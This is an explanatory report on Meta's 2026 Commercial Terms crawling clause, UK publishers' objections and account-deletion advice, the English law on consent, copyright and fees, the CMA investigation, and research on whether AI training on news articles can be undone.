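# How UK publishers and the competition regulator responded to Meta's 2026 scraping terms

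## What Meta's new terms said and why UK publishers objected

In October 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced changes to its Commercial Terms, the contract for businesses that use its platforms and tools. The changes were originally due to take effect on 30 October. Under one clause, a business would authorise Meta to crawl the websites "associated with" its products or services and use their content. A crawler is software that automatically visits web pages and copies their content, a practice also called scraping. Almost every news organisation has at least one Meta business account, and publishers in several countries thought the clause would let Meta use their journalism for AI.

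Much of the UK response came from two organisations and a regulator. The News Media Association (NMA) is the trade body for the UK's national and regional news publishers. Movement for an Open Web (MOW), a campaign group, advised publishers to delete their Meta business accounts before the deadline and complained to the competition authorities. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, opened a formal investigation on 30 October. Meta had already postponed the new terms by then, and on 5 November it paused them without setting a new date and left its existing terms in force (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*).

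### The crawling clause, phrase by phrase

The clause first drew attention on 15 October, when Nieman Lab, a Harvard journalism publication, ran *Meta's new commercial terms will allow the scraping of news sites, legal experts say*. A day later, Rijo (2026) printed the UK English text in *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* and compared it with the version in force since March 2024.

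It opens with the words "You authorise us (or any entity acting on our behalf)". The words in brackets extend the permission to contractors and anyone else collecting content for Meta. "You" is any business that uses a Meta product for commercial purposes. Heaton (2026), in *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website*, lists running advertisements, selling products, managing a Page and using Meta's measurement services among the activities that Meta counts as commercial use. The terms therefore cover a newspaper that runs a Facebook Page, even if it has never bought an advertisement there. James Rosewell, MOW's director, argued that the terms would reach any business with a Meta account, whether or not Meta labels it a business account. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers face Oct. 30 deadline over Meta's updated crawling terms*, noted no confirmation of this reading from Meta.

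The permission covers scrapers, bots, spiders and similar software, which may "access, index, cache, analyse, collect, retrieve or crawl" the sites. Meta may also "periodically pull updates". The most unusual item is the right to "create test credentials", which in software work are normally dummy logins for checking that a site functions. *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell, told Nieman Lab the phrase would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" and read what lies behind a registration wall. Nieman Lab asked Meta whether the credentials would also get past paywalls, and Meta declined to answer. This matters to publishers that depend on subscriptions, because they charge for access to the articles behind their paywalls.

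Two phrases decide which sites are in scope. The first covers domains, pages and URLs "associated with your products or services", but the terms do not define "associated". Rijo observed that a retailer could take this to mean its product pages, while a publisher's product is its journalism, so the phrase could cover its whole site and archive. The second covers pages "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products. As written, this is not limited to the business's own domains. A reader who posts a link to an article makes that article available through Meta. Rijo noted that the terms do not explain how a business could give permission for a site it does not run. Under ordinary principles it could not, because a licence from someone who does not own the copyright gives the recipient no rights. The phrase is more dangerous to a publisher that has accepted the terms, because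 its own consent then covers whatever its readers share.

The 15 October version allowed Meta to use content from these sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" its products and services. Meta's list of products includes its AI products, so "train" clearly covered training AI. Grimmelmann read the wording as permission to train AI on any content from publishers' sites and possibly to use some of that content to compete with them.

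Other changes in the same section drew less notice. The 2024 terms dealt only with content that a business posted or uploaded to Meta's platforms, and required the business to secure the rights for Meta to display and distribute it. The new version added a right to create derivative works from that content. The terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim over the content. *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), sent on 22 October by the American publishers' trade body News/Media Alliance (separate from the UK's NMA), objected that this amounted to an impossible warranty. Newspapers print agency copy, freelance photographs and syndicated columns, often under licences that do not let them pass the rights on. A publisher could therefore promise Meta rights it does not own and have to pay if the owner sues.

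Businesses would accept the new terms by continuing to use Meta's products after the effective date, without signing anything. A business that disagreed had to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes".

### The revision of 16 October

Within about a day of the first report, Meta deleted "train" from the list of uses and replaced the reference to its products in general with "advertising and business products". Accounts differ on the date. Bot Mutiny, drawing on a report in The Verge, put the change on Saturday 17 October. Nieman Lab's second report, *Legal experts warn Meta's new terms still grant broad scraping permissions, despite language changes*, appeared that Saturday but placed the revision on "Friday afternoon", in a passage quoted in Heer's (2026) *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*. Tameez's later chronology and Guaglione's (2026)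 *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* both give 16 October. Friday 16 October is the better date, and the 17th is probably when news of the change came out.

Some British readers may have kept seeing the older text. Heaton, who writes for a technology consultancy in Sheffield, still quoted the clause with "train" in it on 19 October. Heaton may have copied the passage earlier, or Meta may have been slow to update its UK page. Events the following week give some support to the second explanation. After Meta announced its first postponement, the UK English preview still showed the old effective date for hours.

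The lawyers whom Nieman Lab consulted thought the revision left most of the permission in place. The authority to crawl and the right to create test credentials did not depend on the deleted word. Grimmelmann said that the permission to develop advertising and business products was "still broad enough to drive a truck through". Matt Topic, an American media lawyer, said, "I think 'develop' is broad enough to include 'train'."

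The new limit depends on the phrase "advertising and business products", which is also undefined. Meta sells AI tools to businesses, including tools that generate advertisements, and News/Media Alliance noted that the revised terms incorporate by reference Meta's Business Agents, which are AI systems for companies to use. A model trained for one of those tools would seem to fall within the limit. On a natural reading, the revision makes it harder for Meta to justify training a model for a general consumer chatbot, but Meta would still have to explain how the limit applies if the same underlying model served both the chatbot and the advertising tools.

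These are American lawyers' interpretations of what Meta could argue under a contract offered worldwide. Topic was unsure that a court would enforce the original provision, but advised publishers to assume that one would.

### Meta's account

Meta rejected the publishers' interpretation from the start. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the update brought together language on crawling that had been scattered across several sets of terms, including those for generative AI in advertising. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said reports that the terms would allow the scraping of news sites were "false". After Meta revised the terms, another spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said that the crawling terms had only ever applied to advertising and business products and that Meta had now made this clear in the text. The company told Press Gazette, a UK journalism trade publication,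 that the change was "not about scraping news sites".

Meta said the change was meant to let it read product details from shopping sites, which can serve an innocent purpose. A shop that advertises on Instagram wants its prices, pictures and stock levels to be correct, and Meta can keep them correct by visiting the shop's website. Test credentials could help Meta check that a checkout page works.

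The earlier documents weaken Meta's claim that it was only consolidating its terms. According to Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, the 2024 Commercial Terms had no crawling clause, and Meta's separate terms for advertisers let it crawl only advertisers' own domains and URLs. Moving that permission into the master contract extended it to every business with a Page. Meta may be right that its crawlers would have behaved as before, but the new contract permitted more crawling.

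### robots.txt and whether a contract can override it

Meta's main reassurance was that publishers could keep using robots.txt, a plain text file in which a website's owner can ask particular crawlers to stay away from certain pages or the entire site. The file doesn't block access as a password or firewall does, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to respect it.

Meta runs several crawlers, and the choice of which to name makes a large difference. Heaton summarised the company's own documentation:

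| Crawler | Stated purpose | Exceptions to robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| meta-externalagent | Training AI models, or improving products by indexing content | None listed |
| meta-externalads | Improving advertising and other business products | None listed |
| meta-webindexer | Improving Meta AI's search answers and citing sites in them | None listed |
| facebookexternalhit | Building the preview card for a shared link | May ignore the file during security checks |
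| meta-externalfetcher | Fetching pages that a user has asked Meta's AI to visit | May ignore the file |

A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI training would naturally block meta-externalagent, but the revised clause refers to advertising and business products, which seems to match meta-externalads more closely. News/Media Alliance argued that publishers generally have to admit Meta's advertising crawler for their advertisements to work, and that the terms don't restrict what Meta may do with the pages that crawler collects. If that is correct, robots.txt gives a publisher that advertises on Facebook much less control than Meta's statements suggest. Publishers also have a reason not to block facebookexternalhit, because links to their stories would then appear on Facebook without a headline or picture.

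Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*, found no mention of robots.txt in the contract's preview text a week after the revision. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had already pointed out that the earlier wording did not expressly commit Meta to respecting the file.

It is uncertain whether the clause would override a robots.txt instruction. The argument that it would is that a robots.txt file matters in law chiefly as evidence that the site's owner has not agreed to crawling. An owner who has accepted the Commercial Terms has agreed to crawling by contract, and the contract makes no exception for sites whose robots.txt file disallows it. On this argument, a court might well give the formal permission more weight than the informal request.

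Meta has told publishers repeatedly and in public that robots.txt remains available to them, and it told Press Gazette that the update did not override preferences expressed in the file. A publisher that kept its accounts open because of those statements could argue that Meta should not be allowed to go back on them. The strength of that argument would depend partly on Meta's wording. Meta first told Nieman Lab that owners could "manage how their content is accessed" through robots.txt. After the revision, it said they could use the file "to signal their preferences", which is compatible with Meta crawling anyway. A promise in the terms to obey robots.txt would have settled the matter, and News/Media Alliance asked Meta to put its commitments there.

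### What the permission is worth in the UK

In the United States, AI developers defend training on copyrighted work as fair use, a flexible exception that courts apply case by case, and the results have been mixed. Heer (2026) suggested in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* that the terms could protect Meta from that uncertainty, because a company with the owner's permission does not need to argue fair use.

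UK law has no general fair use defence. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying the whole or a substantial part of a work without a licence is an infringement unless a specific exception applies, and storing the work electronically counts as copying. One exception lets people analyse text and data by computer, provided they already have lawful access to it and their sole purpose is non-commercial research. No equivalent exception covers commercial research or products. A company that copies newspaper articles in the UK to train a commercial model therefore usually needs the publishers' permission, which they can give through a clause in a contract.

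The protection has a gap when the copying happens abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court decided in November 2025, the picture agency Getty dropped its claim about how an image generator was trained because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The court rejected the argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. A UK publisher whose articles Meta copied and used abroad might have to sue under foreign law, and consent through the Commercial Terms would weaken its case there too.

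In December 2024 the government consulted on a new copyright exception, its preferred option, that would allow commercial AI training unless the owner had opted out. Writers, musicians and publishers strongly opposed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required the government to report on copyright and AI, and in that report, in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The report left the 1988 Act unchanged for now, so publishers still had their existing right under it when they faced Meta's terms.

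Some publishers have sold that right to Meta. In December 2025 Meta announced agreements with publishers including CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and USA Today to supply news to its Meta AI assistant. In March 2026 News Corp, the owner of The Times and The Sun, reached an AI licensing agreement with Meta reportedly worth up to $50 million a year. The trade press calls what publishers sell in these agreements "AI rights", meaning the power to permit, refuse or charge for the use of their content in AI systems.

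News/Media Alliance argued that a buyer that already has permission to use content for free has less reason to pay for it, and added that Meta had not confirmed whether the new terms would leave existing agreements with publishers intact. The effect would probably be greatest for smaller publishers that had not yet sold a licence, since those with a signed licence can at least point to their own negotiated terms. The revision of 16 October reduces the threat somewhat, because the paid agreements concern a consumer assistant and the revised clause concerns business products. The size of that reduction depends on what the undefined phrase means.

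### The objections from UK publishers

Ponsford (2026) reported on 19 October, in *Publishers urged to delete Facebook and Instagram accounts over T&Cs change*, that the NMA's chief executive, Theo Bamber, had called the terms a "shameless landgrab" and asked ministers and regulators to prevent a "dreadful precedent". Bamber described the purpose as training AI products, which matches the original text more closely than the revised one. The worry about precedent applies even if the purpose is not training, because if one platform could obtain a licence to outside websites by updating its terms of business, others with similar power over publishers could try the same.

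Rosewell was concerned about timing. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a very large body of text, and developers have no reliable way to remove one publisher's contribution afterwards. A publisher that won its case a year later might receive money but could not get its content taken out of the model. This was a reason to act before 30 October if Meta was going to use the permission for training, which Meta denied.

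Publishers also objected to how Meta asked for permission. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, compared the arrangement to what competition law calls tying, where a company refuses to supply one product unless the customer takes another. A business that wants a Facebook Page or an advertising account also has to give Meta permission to crawl. Angela Mills Wade, executive director of the European Publishers Council, an association of media companies, argued that any use beyond what the requested service needs should require separate, express authorisation.

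Meta offered no such choice. A publisher that wanted to refuse the clause had to give up its business presence on Meta's properties, and Meta's size made that difficult. Press Gazette estimated that Google and Meta together took at least £28 billion of the £46.7 billion spent on advertising in the UK in the previous year. The average UK internet user spent 79 minutes a day on Meta's properties in April 2026, according to the audience measurement service Ipsos iris.

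## The call to delete Facebook and Instagram accounts

Publishers could not refuse the crawling clause and keep their business accounts, so MOW told them to stop using the accounts and delete them before 30 October, when the new terms were due to take effect. Ponsford reported the advice in Press Gazette on 19 October. It covered Facebook Pages, Instagram business accounts, WhatsApp Business, Ads Manager, and Business Manager or Business Suite, the dashboards companies use to run their Pages and advertising. MOW also advised publishers to rewrite the terms of their own websites to prohibit all scraping and charge a fee for it.

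MOW's director, James Rosewell, called the harm "imminent and irreversible". The advice to delete accounts works only if keeping an account counts as consent to the new terms and deleting it withholds that consent. There is fair support for both points in English law. But deletion would have protected publishers less than the advice implied, and some would have lost a good deal by it.

### Acceptance by continued use

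Under the March 2024 version of Meta's terms, a business already agreed to be bound by an update if it kept using Meta's products commercially "after any notice of an update". *Policy updates binding on continued use* (2026), a record from the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas, reproduces the clause. ConductAtlas counts similar clauses on 284 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

Taken literally, this one would have applied to publishers well before 30 October. Meta's notice appeared in Business Suite on 2 October, according to the start-up blog Mean CEO's *Using Facebook or Instagram for Business?*, so a newspaper that posted a story on 3 October had continued to use the service after notice. The more natural reading is that the old terms applied until the new ones took effect, since Meta had set a later date for that. MOW's deadline assumes that reading, and a court would probably adopt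 it.

English law recognises acceptance by conduct, though it does not usually treat silence as acceptance. In *Brogden v Metropolitan Railway* (1877), the House of Lords held a coal supplier to a draft agreement that the railway had never formally accepted, because both sides had traded on its terms. Posting to a Page is also conduct, and the publisher has already agreed that continuing to post will count as acceptance. Meta does not need a signature, because it wanted a non-exclusive licence, which a copyright owner can grant by conduct. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires signed writing for an assignment of copyright or an exclusive licence.

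A publisher could reply that Meta had not pointed out the clause. The leading case is *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1988), in which a picture library sent an advertising agency 47 transparencies with a delivery note that set a charge of £5 a day for each one returned late. The agency forgot about them and was billed £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the charge because the library had not done enough to point out such an onerous term, and awarded a much smaller sum.

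Meta's notice looks weak by that standard. Mean CEO reports that Meta presented the update as a merger of several documents to "reduce overlap between our agreements". Stephen Beale, editor of the website The Steampunk Explorer, found the crawling paragraph only by comparing the old and new terms in Microsoft Word. He published his finding on 14 October, a day before Nieman Lab's report. A newspaper whose trade body had spent two weeks denouncing the clause could not plausibly say that it never knew about it, though a café with an Instagram account could.

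Publishers might also have stayed and objected. In its letter of 22 October, News/Media Alliance gave notice that its members did not consent to the terms and reserved their legal rights. English courts have sometimes accepted this kind of collective protest. In *Abrahall v Nottingham City Council* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that council staff had not accepted a pay freeze by continuing to work, partly because their unions had objected to it. But the staff had not agreed beforehand that continuing to work would count as consent to a change, whereas Meta's business customers had agreed to something very similar. Critics quoted in The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), a republished Associated Press story, expected the update to apply to business clients "regardless of opposition". A written objection would have taken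 little effort and been worth sending, but a publisher could not have relied on it.

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 is of limited use here. A court can use it to strike down an unreasonable standard term that lets one business perform a contract very differently from what the other reasonably expected. However, the relevant sections do not apply to a contract so far as it creates or transfers a right in copyright, and Meta would argue that this exclusion covers a licence to copy a website.

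English law might not govern the dispute. In its *Complaint* (2023) against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, Meta relied on a clause in its Commercial Terms that sent disputes to the Californian courts. Mean CEO notes that the 2026 version also had an arbitration clause, the only part of the new terms a business could opt out of. A local newspaper might therefore have had a respectable argument about notice but nowhere it could afford to make it. On balance, MOW was right to tell publishers to assume that staying on the platforms meant accepting the terms.

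### Accounts that Meta does not label "business"

The wording largely supports Rosewell's view that the terms would apply to any business with a Meta account. ConductAtlas quotes the Commercial Terms as governing use of Meta's products "for business or commercial purposes", so the purpose of the use matters more than how the account is labelled.

A reporter's personal Facebook profile is a harder case. If the reporter uses it to promote the newspaper's stories, Meta could fairly call that commercial use, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reporter has licensed the newspaper's website. Under the 1988 Act, copyright in work that employees produce as part of their jobs normally belongs to the employer, and few reporters have authority to license it. Meta would have to show that the newspaper was using Facebook through its staff. That is easier to argue about an editor who runs the official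 Page than about a sports writer who shares match reports with friends.

If Rosewell's reading is correct, MOW's list was too short. Kubicki includes Messenger and WhatsApp channels among the uses covered by the terms, but MOW did not mention them. Many publishers also use Meta's software on their own websites, for example to let readers log in with Facebook or share an article. Meta's Platform Terms for developers and website operators apply to those tools and list the Commercial Terms among the other contracts that may apply. A newspaper that deleted every account MOW named could therefore, arguably, still have been using Meta's products for business because of a button at the foot of each article. To leave fully, it would have had to remove this code as well.

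### What deletion would have protected

ConductAtlas' *Stop use option on disagreement with updates* (2026) records a clause requiring businesses that disagreed with the terms to stop using the products commercially. The terms did not require anyone to delete anything, but deletion is the clearest way to show that use has stopped. Leaving a Page online without posting to it is riskier, since the Page still advertises the newspaper and sends readers to its site. Deactivation falls somewhere in between. According to The Star's *How to delete Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), deactivating a Facebook account hides it from other users but leaves the posts, photographs and videos in place, and the owner can reactivate it at any time.

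This difference matters because deletion is hard to undo. Facebook gives users 30 days to cancel the deletion of an account, after which the followers and posting history are gone. Meta could change its terms at any time, and did so within two days of Nieman Lab's first report. Rosewell's argument about irreversibility concerned training, which Meta denied it would do, but losing an audience built over perhaps fifteen years would also be irreversible. A publisher unsure which loss was worse would probably have done better to stop all use on 29 October, hide the Page and wait. Meta might have treated a hidden Page as continued use, but the publisher could still have returned.

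MOW was right to insist on acting before the date. A publisher that left in time would have given Meta no new permission, so Meta would have needed some other licence or legal exception to copy its articles in the UK. Leaving later would have achieved much less. The sentence allowing Meta to use crawled content, as Bot Mutiny quoted it, has no end date. Even if the permission to crawl ended with the contract, copying that was lawful at the time would not become unlawful afterwards. Facebook's general user terms end when a user deletes an account, except for certain provisions, and under the Platform Terms a website operator's licence to Meta continues after the operator stops using the tools.

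Deleting accounts could not recover the data Meta already had. In May 2025 Meta was preparing to train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe unless users opted out, according to the EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters. Its members were unsure whether the people who ran their business pages would also opt out. Meta had announced similar training on public posts by UK adults in September 2024. Its crawlers had also been visiting the open web for some time. Mean CEO reports that Meta accounted for 7.5% of AI and search crawler traffic in July 2025, and that only 19% of leading websites blocked the crawler Meta uses for AI training. The advertising terms in force throughout the dispute already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to Southern (2026) in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

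Leaving would not have kept Meta's crawlers off a publisher's site either. Readers would still have posted links to its stories, and Facebook would still have fetched the linked pages to build previews. Those readers can't license a newspaper's copyright, and neither can a restaurant that has accepted the Commercial Terms and links to the paper's review of it. Deletion would therefore have deprived Meta of a legal defence without reducing its visits to the site. To reduce those visits, a publisher needs robots.txt, which Meta can disregard, or a technical block on its server.

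### Charging Meta for scraping

MOW also advised publishers to address crawling they had not agreed to by stating in their website terms that they prohibit scraping and that anyone who scrapes the site owes a fee. Ponsford linked the idea to an existing plan for publishers to bill AI companies for unwanted scraping and sue those that didn't pay. To charge the fee, a publisher would have to find the crawler in its server logs, identify its operator, count the pages it took and send an invoice.

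The difficulty is showing that the operator agreed to pay. The best English precedent for publishers is *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), in which a motorist overstayed a two-hour parking limit at a retail park in Chelmsford by nearly an hour and was charged £85. Prominent signs had set out the limit and the charge, and the Supreme Court enforced the charge. By analogy, a company that sends a crawler onto a website with a clear notice accepts the terms in that notice.

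The analogy is weakest on notice. Beavis drove past large signs, whereas a crawler can copy a thousand articles without anyone at the company running it opening the terms and conditions page. *Interfoto* is another obstacle, because an unusual fee behind a footer link is much like an unusual fee on a delivery note. Meta itself lost on a similar point in January 2024, when a Californian judge, Edward Chen, ruled that its terms of service bound only users who were logged in, and so did not stop Bright Data collecting public data while logged out. Meta then dropped its remaining claim and gave up its right to appeal, according to Walker in *Bright Data v Meta 2026*. The decision doesn't bind English courts, but Meta would surely cite its reasoning against any publisher that sent it a bill.

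A publisher can strengthen its position by writing to Meta directly with its terms and prices. Meta could not then credibly claim that it was unaware of them, although it could still deny that crawling amounted to agreement. The publisher's case is stronger still for pages that require registration, because a person or program normally has to accept the site's terms by ticking a box to create an account. Ticking a box in this way is a common way to make a contract.

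The size and form of the fee matter too. English courts won't enforce a penalty, meaning a charge for breach of contract that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. The Supreme Court upheld the £85 charge because the car park had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces turning over. MOW's formula forbids scraping and then charges for it, so the fee is a consequence of breach and is open to challenge as a penalty. A publisher could largely avoid this problem by offering a paid licence to crawl at a stated price per page, since the rule doesn't apply to the price of something a contract permits. It would then have to let anyone willing to pay crawl its site.

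If the contract claim fails, a publisher can still claim for copyright infringement. An owner who proves infringement can usually recover at least the fee that a willing buyer would have paid. A published price list is some evidence of that fee, especially if other companies have paid the listed prices, and this may be the scheme's most valuable feature. But the publisher still has to prove who did the copying and where. News/Media Alliance pointed out that Meta's terms did not promise to limit scraping to crawlers that identify themselves. Without that identification, a publisher cannot easily tell which company to invoice.

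The scheme also works badly for a publisher that keeps its Meta accounts. Meta could respond to the invoice by citing the Commercial Terms, under which the publisher had authorised the crawling free of charge. A court would then have to decide which contract prevailed, and the publisher's specific permission to Meta might well override its general notice to everyone.

### A local newspaper's choice

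The Marlsea Courier is an invented weekly newspaper with a Facebook Page, an advertising account that it uses to sell subscriptions, and a website with most of its articles behind a paywall. Its staff write the local news. Freelances supply many of the photographs under licences that cover the Courier's own publications, and a news agency supplies national stories on similar terms. The table covers only copying in the UK, on the assumption that the clause took effect as Meta drafted it.

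| Material | If the Courier stays | If it leaves before the date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff articles on open pages | Meta can claim a licence | Meta has no licence from the Courier |
| Staff articles behind the paywall | Meta can claim a licence and permission to create accounts | Meta has neither |
| Freelance photographs and agency copy | Meta gets no valid licence, and the Courier may be liable | Meta gets no licence, and the Courier has promised nothing |
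| Articles that readers link to | Meta can claim a licence for staff work | Readers cannot license them, though crawlers may still visit |
| Posts already on Facebook | Existing permissions continue | Posts disappear from view, but Meta may already have used them |

The Courier has most to lose from the scraping of its paywalled content. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access data on a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. If the Courier had agreed that Meta could create test credentials and collect "any content available" through its site, Meta would have a ready defence to that charge and to a claim for breach of the subscription terms. Meta would not say whether it intended to use the permission this way. The question would no longer affect the Courier if it deleted its accounts.

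The photographs are a different problem because the Courier cannot license what it does not own. A freelance photographer is normally the first owner of copyright in a picture and keeps that copyright unless they assign it in signed writing. A newspaper with permission to print the picture can pass on only the rights its licence allows. If Meta copied the photograph in the UK, the photographer could sue, and Meta's belief that it had the Courier's permission would not be a defence.

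The photographer might also sue the Courier. Authorising someone else's unlawful copying is an infringement under the 1988 Act, and the House of Lords said in *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988) that authorising includes purporting to grant a right one doesn't have. Accepting the crawling clause looks close to that. The Courier would probably have broken its contract with the news agency as well. Meta could then rely on its indemnity from the Courier, if that covers crawled pages as well as posted content. If the photographer had 200 pictures in the Courier's archive and a court valued a licence at £150 for each, the claim would come to £30,000, which Meta could ask the Courier to pay.

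The same problem would arise if Meta copied the material for an advertising tool instead of training a model. A publisher that kept its accounts could have reduced the risk by writing to its freelances and agencies, or by telling Meta which material it had no power to license. But sorting decades of pictures by contract would take a small newsroom months.

### The audience a publisher would give up

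The Courier has to weigh all this against the readers who reach it through Facebook and Instagram. The Ipsos iris figure of 79 minutes a day covers all the time people in the UK spend on Meta's properties, not just the time they spend on news. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its 2024 survey that about three in ten UK adults used Facebook as a source of news.

Facebook is worth far less to publishers than it was at its peak. Reuters Institute's *As social media turns away from the news, publishers meet audiences* describes how publishers invested in reaching Facebook's News Feed as social media grew, with 46% of its survey respondents getting news that way by 2016. The platforms then gave news less prominence. According to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, which the Reuters Institute published in January 2025, traffic from Facebook to news sites fell 67% over two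 years. The figure covers news sites in many countries, and individual UK publishers will differ. If the Courier had once received 30% of its visits from Facebook and its other traffic had held steady, the same fall would have cut Facebook's share of its visits to about 12%.

It would keep some of that after leaving, because readers would go on sharing its articles, but it would lose the visits from its own posts, its followers and the ability to advertise subscriptions to people in the town. A national newspaper with an app and many subscribers could perhaps absorb this. News/Media Alliance thought local and independent publishers were the least able to leave. Where Facebook groups have replaced the noticeboard, a weekly newspaper has few other cheap ways to reach people who don't already read it.

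Press Gazette reported that Facebook had already restricted the pages of several UK local publishers, who could find no effective way to appeal. In one case Facebook quickly restored a page but locked a journalist out of personal Facebook, Messenger and Instagram accounts for days, until Press Gazette intervened. These cases showed how much newsrooms depended on the platform, which was a reason to reject MOW's advice, but also that staying gave them no secure access to their audience, which was a reason to follow it.

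The commercial case for leaving varied by publisher. Publishers could look up their Facebook traffic, but most would have had to guess whether Meta would use the permission and how much an AI company would pay for their archive if it had to. For a small newspaper with no licensing deal in prospect, it was hard to justify, on commercial grounds alone, giving up an existing audience to protect income it might never receive. The case for leaving was stronger for a publisher with a valuable paywalled archive, a lot of third-party material and little traffic from Meta.

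### Publishers that left

By early November at least two publishers had announced that they were leaving. Brooker (2026), in *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*, named the local newspapers Fjell-Ljom, in the Norwegian town of Røros, and McKinley Park News, in the United States. Both are small, which is some evidence that smaller publishers could afford to leave.

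No UK publisher appears to have announced that it was leaving, or that it had considered MOW's advice and decided to stay. A small title could have closed its Page without press coverage, but probably no large UK group did so, since the trade press would almost certainly have reported a national newspaper leaving Facebook. Theo Bamber of the NMA told Brooker that Meta was "holding news publishers over a barrel", which could explain why they might object to the contract and still use the service.

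Publishers also had less reason to hurry as the weeks passed. Meta first moved the deadline to 20 November and then, as Tameez reported on 5 November, delayed the terms indefinitely. A publisher that had deleted its accounts in October would have given up its followers to avoid a clause that had still not taken effect in early December.

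## The complaints to regulators and ministers

Deleting an account would have protected only the publisher that deleted it. MOW and the NMA also wanted the authorities to stop the terms for everyone. MOW asked competition regulators in London and Brussels to suspend the terms while examining them. The NMA directed much of its effort at ministers, who it thought should publicly support the CMA. When the CMA (2026) announced its investigation on 30 October, it named both groups among the organisations whose concerns it had heard.

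### MOW's case against the terms

MOW started in 2020 as Marketers for an Open Web. Its members include digital advertisers and publishers, according to *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which is based on a Reuters report. MOW has generally not named them, citing the risk of retaliation from large platforms, so outsiders can't tell how many newspapers supported the complaint. Rosewell also runs 51Degrees, which sells data about visitors' devices to websites and advertising firms. Such firms depend on Google's and Meta's advertising systems and sometimes compete with them. Most complainants in competition cases have a similar commercial interest, which doesn't make them wrong, but an advertising firm and a local newspaper might want different things from a settlement.

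The group has persuaded regulators to open cases before. In November 2020 it asked the CMA to delay Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from the Chrome browser. These small files let advertisers follow people between websites. The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 and accepted binding promises from Google a year later, but never ordered it to suspend the plan. In July 2025 MOW joined a complaint to the European Commission about the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. That complaint also asked for a temporary order. The Commission opened a formal case five months later but did not issue a temporary order at that stage.

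Rosewell told Ponsford on 19 October that MOW was preparing a challenge to Meta's terms, and argued that a joint UK and EU approach "with common evidence and signatories" would carry more weight than separate ones. Reuters reported the two complaints on 22 October. MOW's co-founder Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer, said many businesses effectively had no choice but to use Meta. He said the terms would make them "sign away the rights to their digital content" without an opt-out, and that Meta could then use the content in AI services that competed with them. The News International's *Meta faces pressure as publishers and advertisers urge EU, UK to suspend* (2026) quotes a statement in which Cowen added that Meta would have "a free hand to scrape content from nearly every website in the world".

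The last claim goes too far, since the terms don't give Meta a licence from website owners who never accepted them. The point about lack of choice is much better supported, at least for local newspapers that have few other ways to reach readers.

Meta's revision of 16 October, which limited the use of crawled content to "advertising and business products", narrowed Cowen's argument about competing services but did not refute it. An advertising tool doesn't compete with a newspaper for readers, as a chatbot that answers questions about the news does, but it does compete for advertisers. A shop that can produce a good advertisement on Facebook in two minutes has less reason to buy space in the local paper. If Meta used the paper's own articles to improve that tool, the paper would have helped a rival for the advertising that provides much of its income.

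Meta replied that the update did not change how it used crawlers. *UK competition watchdog 'very alive' to risks from sweeping Meta scraping change* (Tobitt, 2026) reported on 21 October that the CMA was already talking to the company. The two sides met that day, so the complaint probably did not start the talks, unless MOW had sent it some time before Reuters wrote about it. A CMA spokesperson described "urgent discussions with Meta as we consider our next steps", while the Commission, which was also a recipient of MOW's joint filing, said only that it would assess the complaint under its normal procedures.

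### Whether training can be undone

MOW's request for a suspension depended on urgency, which Rosewell justified by saying that harm is "irreversible once content has been ingested into models". Whether the harm is irreversible depends on what Meta does with a page after crawling it. If Meta keeps a copy in a database, to check a price or to let an assistant look up an article for a user, it can delete that copy, and the article then contributes nothing further. Training leaves no such file to delete, because each article slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, called weights.

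The certain way to remove an article's influence from a model is to train the model again without it. Retraining a large model could cost many millions of pounds, and no company would do it willingly for one weekly newspaper. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on a particular text.

The results so far mostly support Rosewell. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested several of these methods on material that included BBC news articles. When the method also tried to preserve the model's general abilities, the model kept on average 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. When the researchers then stored the model's weights less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the methods had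 hidden much of the material without removing it.

A model may retain little of an ordinary article. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, could recover almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but very little of most other books they tried. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so one might retain a widely syndicated news story word for word but probably not a parish council report. For most local journalism, the lasting harm would be that Meta had used the work to build a product, and publishers can at least put a price on that use.

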